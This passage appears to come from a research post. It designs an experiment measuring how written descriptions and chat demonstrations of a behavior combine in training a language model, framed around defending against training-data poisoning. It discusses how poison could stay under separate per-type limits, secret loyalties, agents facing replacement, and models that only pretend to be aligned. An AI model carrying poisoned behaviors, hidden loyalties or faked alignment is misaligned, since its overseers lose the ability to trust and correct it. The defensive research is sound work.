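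The highest rate of an unwanted behavior that a developer would accept is realistically far below 40%. On the invented curves, an effect of 1% takes only 3 demonstrations or 76 descriptions. A real curve might start flat. The curve for gibberish apparently does, since 100 documents had almost no effect. Defenders therefore need measurements at small doses of both demonstrations and descriptions, but most experiments have used doses large enough to produce an obvious effect.

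Separate limits for each type are unsafe even if the two kinds of data are merely additive. If a developer permits up to 200 demonstrations and 6,000 descriptions, then 190 of one and 5,700 of the other both pass, although together they amount to almost two full doses. The developer should instead check the sum

demonstrations / 200 + descriptions / 6,000

and keep it below 1 for an additive mixture. With a combination index of 0.5, a half-and-half mixture already reaches the 40% effect when the sum is 0.5.

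This check has to cover several stages of training, because descriptions are more likely to arrive in pretraining and demonstrations in fine-tuning. A team that inspects only the fine-tuning set can't tell whether the model has already read about the behavior. In the experiment by Li and colleagues on agents facing replacement, documents cut the number of demonstrations one model needed to about a fortieth. That result came from training toward good behavior, at the low end of the range. If an unwanted behavior followed the same pattern, a limit of 200 demonstrations would have to fall to 5 once the model had trained on the documents.

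A developer needs records of its training data to check descriptions and demonstrations together. Forethought proposes that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, which they could use to filter the data before training and to guide audits of the finished model. A developer who found a few suspicious transcripts could then search the pretraining text for descriptions of the same behavior. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. A company that doesn't keep its pretraining data can't inspect it later, so it loses part of that advantage.

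Some defenses don't depend on how much poisoned data the attacker uses. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, since no filter can guarantee clean data. This should work well against a fixed harmful command, which looks the same whether the model learned it from descriptions or demonstrations. It would be less reliable against a secret loyalty, because the model could choose actions that look like ordinary work.

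## The experiment that would measure both quantities

A study of 207 training runs could estimate the exchange rate and test whether mixtures are superadditive, using only harmless behaviors of a fictional assistant. The assistant should have a new name, because current models' training data may already include text about Pangolin and its German answers. The examples here use "Pangolin" for simplicity.

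The study would train three behaviors into separate models:

- Pangolin answers in German, which is a surface habit.
- If the question contains a number, Pangolin answers in exactly three sentences. Otherwise it answers as usual. This is a conditional rule.
- When a user is choosing between repairing something and replacing it, Pangolin favors repair, which is a broad preference.

A program can check the first two behaviors, and a grading model can judge the third. None of them is a fixed phrase, because describing one would mean quoting it, which would demonstrate the behavior.

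### One specification for both datasets

The researcher writes a short specification of each behavior and a list of 20 familiar topics. One model then writes both the descriptions and the demonstrations from that specification. The descriptions are 500-token articles that state the behavior in general terms without showing it. The demonstrations are 200-token chats on the same topics, each beginning with a line that gives the assistant's name but no instructions on how to behave.

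Every run makes one pass through 60,000 documents and 10,000 chats, a total of 32 million tokens, with the same LoRA settings. In the control runs, all the documents are neutral articles about other products and all the chats are ordinary. To add a dose, the researcher replaces neutral articles with descriptions, or ordinary chats with demonstrations. Every run therefore has the same number of tokens and optimizer steps, and the same balance of documents and chats.

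One drawback is that the number of descriptions and their share of the text rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered much more than the share for backdoors, but that may not hold for other behaviors. A few extra runs with twice as much neutral text would show whether it does.

The largest dose, 27 million tokens of descriptions, would be large by current standards. *Propensities Please* (2026), which uses SDF to expose models that only pretend to be aligned, reports good recall of one or two facts after about one million tokens. Its usual dose is two million, the length of 4,000 of the descriptions proposed here. The doses in this experiment need to be much higher because a model can often recite a description before it acts on it.

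### Doses and mixtures

Each kind of data has five doses, each three times the previous one. The table shows the effect each dose would have according to the invented curves from earlier.

| Demonstrations alone | Effect (invented) | Descriptions alone | Effect (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 10% | 667 | 8% |
| 100 | 25% | 2,000 | 20% |
| 300 | 50% | 6,000 | 40% |
| 900 | 75% | 18,000 | 60% |
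| 2,700 | 90% | 54,000 | 72% |

These doses produce between 10% and 90% of each curve's maximum effect, the range that *Standardized assays to monitor drug sensitivity in hematologic cancers* recommends for testing drug combinations. The range of demonstrations is similar to that in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), which trained a model on seven amounts of data, from 50 to 5,000 examples, for each of 30 tasks. Nobody knows where the real curves lie, so the researcher would first run a pilot with four widely spaced doses of each kind and then adjust the table.

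The mixtures follow a fixed-ratio design, also called a ray design because mixtures with the same ratio lie on a straight line from the origin when one dose is plotted against the other. On the invented curves, either 200 demonstrations or 6,000 descriptions produce a 40% effect, so each amount counts as a full dose. The mixtures take a quarter, half or three-quarters of their dose from demonstrations and the rest from descriptions. The researcher tests each ratio at a quarter, half, one and two times the full dose.

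A study of two hormone-like substances in zebrafish, *Mixture Concentration-Response Modeling Reveals Antagonistic Effects of Estradiol and Genistein in Combination*, used almost the same layout. It tested five doses of each substance alone and five doses of each of three mixtures, in ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3 by relative potency.

Testing several totals helps to separate the rules for predicting a mixture's effect. For the half-and-half mixture, the invented curves give these predictions:

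| Demonstrations + descriptions | Loewe additivity | Bliss independence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 + 750 | 15% | 16% |
| 50 + 1,500 | 26% | 28% |
| 100 + 3,000 | 40% | 45% |
| 200 + 6,000 | 55% | 64% |

The two rules are almost indistinguishable at the smallest total and differ by 9 points at the largest.

### Familiar and held-out situations

Each model answers 400 questions about familiar topics and 400 in situations that neither dataset mentions. For the German habit, these situations could include drafting an email, writing comments in a computer program and answering a question in French. For the conditional rule, every number could appear in digits in the training data and in words in the test. For the preference, training could cover household goods and the test could cover clothes and software. The specification has to state in advance what Pangolin should do in each case.

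The wording of the questions should also be new. Baines and colleagues wrote 100 templates for presenting their crew assignments and kept 10 for testing.

Testing the conditional rule also requires questions without numbers. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each AuditBench behavior only in scenarios where it should appear, and such a test can't detect a model that gives three-sentence answers to every question.

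To test the repair preference, the researcher can vary the price of repair relative to replacement. Baines and colleagues similarly varied how much more the Charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. Models trained on Charter documents and ambiguous examples kept choosing the Charter's crew as the difference grew. When 2% of the examples favored the cheapest crew, the models chose the Charter's crew less often as it became more expensive. Two Pangolin models might both recommend repair when it costs half as much as replacement, but only one might still do so when it costs twice as much.

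After the first round of tests, every model trains on the same 5,000 ordinary chats and is tested again. The two rounds give one exchange rate for the effect immediately after training and another for the effect that remains after the chats.

### Testing the order

The main runs mix descriptions and demonstrations throughout training. A separate test, with 200 demonstrations and 6,000 descriptions, puts all the descriptions in the first half of training and all the demonstrations in the second, or the reverse. The neutral articles and ordinary chats stay evenly spread, so only the timing of the Pangolin material changes.

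If putting the descriptions first works best, they may have helped the model interpret the demonstrations. But demonstrations might have a stronger effect when they come late, whether or not the model has read any descriptions. The test therefore needs four more conditions: descriptions alone in the first half, descriptions alone in the second, and the same two for demonstrations. These let the researcher predict the effect of each order and see whether the mixture does better than predicted.

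### The number of runs

| Part of the study | Conditions per behavior | Runs per condition | Runs for three behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Descriptions alone | 5 | 3 | 45 |
| Demonstrations alone | 5 | 3 | 45 |
| Mixtures | 12 | 3 | 108 |
| **Main study** | **23** | | **207** |
| Pilot | 8 | 1 | 24 |
| Order test | 6 | 3 | 54 |
| **Total** | | | **285** |

The 285 runs would process about 9 billion tokens, not counting the ordinary chats afterwards. By comparison, Baines and colleagues used up to a billion tokens to midtrain a single model. The largest dose of descriptions for all three behaviors comes to 81 million tokens, which would cost between about $65 and $320 to write at the prices Slocum and colleagues reported.

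Repeated runs differ only in random choices, such as the order of the texts and which descriptions make up a dose. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) says comparisons between such runs are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, and Baines and colleagues give the same reason for training most of their models only once.

### Why one run per condition is not enough

Suppose a model's true rate of German answers is 40%. In a test of N = 400 questions, the standard error of the measured rate is

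√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.4 × 0.6/400) = 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. The difference between this model and one with a true rate of 45% has a standard error of 3.5 points. The 5-point gap between the models is only 1.4 times that, too little to rule out chance.

Differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve language models, trained each of its models three times. The standard deviation between runs was mostly between 1 and 3 points but reached 6.9 on one set of coding tasks. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three runs of the same fine-tuning, more than the effect of any change in data or method the study tested. Safety measurements can vary as much. The most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) was a small Llama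 model whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across runs.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

r = 7.85 × (v₁ + v₂) / d²

runs, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of a single run's result in the two conditions. Each is the square of the sampling error plus the square of the standard deviation between runs. With 400 questions per run, the formula gives:

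| Standard deviation between runs | To separate 40% from 45% | To separate 55% from 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 runs per condition | 2 |
| 3 points | 10 | 3 |
| 7 points | 35 | 11 |

The smallest numbers are somewhat optimistic, because the researcher also has to estimate the variation between runs. More questions help only up to a point. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, distinguishing 40% from 45% would take 6 runs per condition even with unlimited questions.

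The main study has only three runs per condition, but the researcher fits a curve through all 15 runs for each kind of data, so every run contributes to the estimate. If the invented curves are right and the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 37 for the true exchange rate of 30 at the 40% level. At the 70% level, where the true rate is 60, the interval widens to about 40 to 90. With four totals of the half-and-half mixture, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a combination index of 0.8, a saving of a fifth. These calculations assume that the fitted curves have the right shape and that the index is the same at every total.

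Finding no clear departure from additivity wouldn't show that the mixture is additive, because the measurements may be too imprecise to detect one. Stork, Gennings and colleagues combine a fixed-ratio design with equivalence testing, which requires additivity to be shown rather than assumed. The researcher would set a margin in advance, such as an index between 0.8 and 1.25, and claim additivity only if the whole confidence interval falls inside it. If the true index is 1, the main study's interval would run from about 0.86 to 1.17, which is narrow enough to support the claim.

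### Four cells, fixed ratios or a full grid

The smallest alternative is the four-cell test. With three runs per cell, it would take 36 runs for the three behaviors. It can detect a large surplus at one pair of doses, but it can't measure an exchange rate or test Loewe additivity.

Without dose-response curves, the researcher also can't rule out that a steep curve caused the surplus. Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, repeat earlier advice that an experiment with fewer than three dose levels of any drug probably can't demonstrate synergy.

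A four-cell test also has limited sensitivity because its surplus over simple addition combines the errors of four measurements. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, the surplus must be about 22 points to be detected reliably with one run per cell, or about 12 points with three. The 45-point surplus in GLM on the trading-clerk task is well above these limits, unlike many smaller differences in single-run experiments.

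A full grid would combine six levels of each kind of data, including zero, for 36 conditions and 324 runs. A few demonstrations might be enough to get a model to act on a large number of descriptions, and the fixed-ratio mixtures could miss this effect because they contain only 10 to 90 descriptions per demonstration. The grid would include much more unequal mixtures, such as 33 demonstrations with 54,000 descriptions. *Combination of the BK-Channel Antagonist ENA-001 and Naloxone*, a study of fentanyl-induced breathing problems in rats, acknowledges that its result describes the two drugs' interaction only at the one fixed ratio it tested.

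The researcher could cover this case without testing every combination by adding different small numbers of demonstrations to one large set of descriptions. Drug researchers call this an anchored design. Li and colleagues used one when they combined 41 million tokens of documents with varying numbers of demonstrations.

*Optimized Rhombic Experimental Dynamic Checkerboard Designs to Elucidate Pharmacodynamic Drug Interactions* describes a ten-by-ten grid for antibiotics, which would take 900 runs here, and a four-by-four grid, which would take 144. The smaller grid would need fewer runs than the fixed-ratio study, but it has only three nonzero doses of each kind. Three doses are barely enough to fit a curve with unknown position, steepness and ceiling, and they leave no extra doses for checking its shape.

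The statistical literature favors fixed ratios mainly because they require testing fewer combinations. Coffey, Gennings and colleagues point out in *D-Optimal experimental designs to test for departure from additivity* that a full grid can become prohibitively large when a mixture has many ingredients. That argument is weaker with only two ingredients, but they add that well-chosen doses also make a fixed-ratio design better at detecting departures from additivity. *Experimental design and sample size determination for testing synergism* (2003) shows how to calculate the number of observations a test of two drugs needs.

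Where the doses are placed can matter more than whether they follow fixed ratios or a grid. *Optimal Designs for Identifying Effective Doses in Drug Combination Studies* (Schürmeyer, Sandig and colleagues, 2026) used data on two cancer drugs in mice to compare designs for finding the combinations that give 10% and 50% of the maximum effect. A four-by-four grid would have needed about 25 times as many observations as the best possible design, and two fixed-ratio designs about 14 and 17 times as many. The best design put most of its observations near the combinations of interest. But calculating it requires already knowing the curves, and the design that was best for 10% and 50% did poorly at locating 20% and 80%.

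For Pangolin, this is a strong reason to run the pilot first. The researcher should then put more runs near the doses that produce the effect she cares about, while keeping enough doses elsewhere to notice any unexpected shape in the curves.

### If every behavior has its own rate

There may be no general exchange rate, only separate rates for particular behaviors. Research on teaching people supports this view. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) found that language's advantage over demonstration grew as the concept became more complex, but disappeared when the teacher couldn't see the features that defined the concept. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that when artificial neural networks taught one another, demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on harder ones.

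These learners received the language or demonstrations while learning a task, whereas a language model must recall a description from training. Still, the results suggest that the exchange rate could be lower for the repair preference than for the German habit, because the repair preference is broader and harder to convey by example.

At the 40% level, the main study could reliably distinguish two behaviors whose rates differ by a factor of about 1.5. A difference of that size would rule out a single rate for all behaviors. Similar rates for all three behaviors would be weaker evidence for a single rate, because a fourth might differ.

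A researcher who takes the skeptical view seriously might therefore drop the mixtures and study more behaviors. The control and the ten single-kind doses take 33 runs per behavior, so the budget of 207 runs would cover six behaviors instead of three. Repeating these conditions for the original three behaviors on a second model would take another 99 runs and show whether the rates also depend on the model.

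A table of rates could still help a developer estimate the rate for a new behavior if the rates followed a pattern, such as falling steadily as behaviors became broader. Three behaviors are too few to establish such a pattern, because the German habit, the three-sentence rule and the repair preference differ in more than breadth.

### What each view predicts

The researcher should write down the predictions before the first run, since afterwards they could make almost any result fit one of the views. The first two views in the table can both be right, each for different test questions.

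| View | Predicted result | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration is worth many descriptions | The exchange rate is far above 1 and rises with the effect, because descriptions have a lower ceiling | The rate is close to 1 or lower, and descriptions reach the same ceiling |
| Descriptions can match or outdo demonstrations | The rate is much lower in held-out situations, where descriptions may have the higher ceiling | The rate is as high in held-out situations as on familiar topics, and descriptions never have the higher ceiling |
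| The two work best together | Mixtures exceed both the Loewe and the Bliss predictions, especially in held-out situations | The combination index stays within the margin for additivity at every ratio, in both kinds of situation |
| Only a table of rates exists | Rates for the three behaviors differ by more than a factor of 1.5 at the same effect | Rates agree across many behaviors and more than one model |

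A combination index clearly above 1 would contradict the third view more directly than additivity would.
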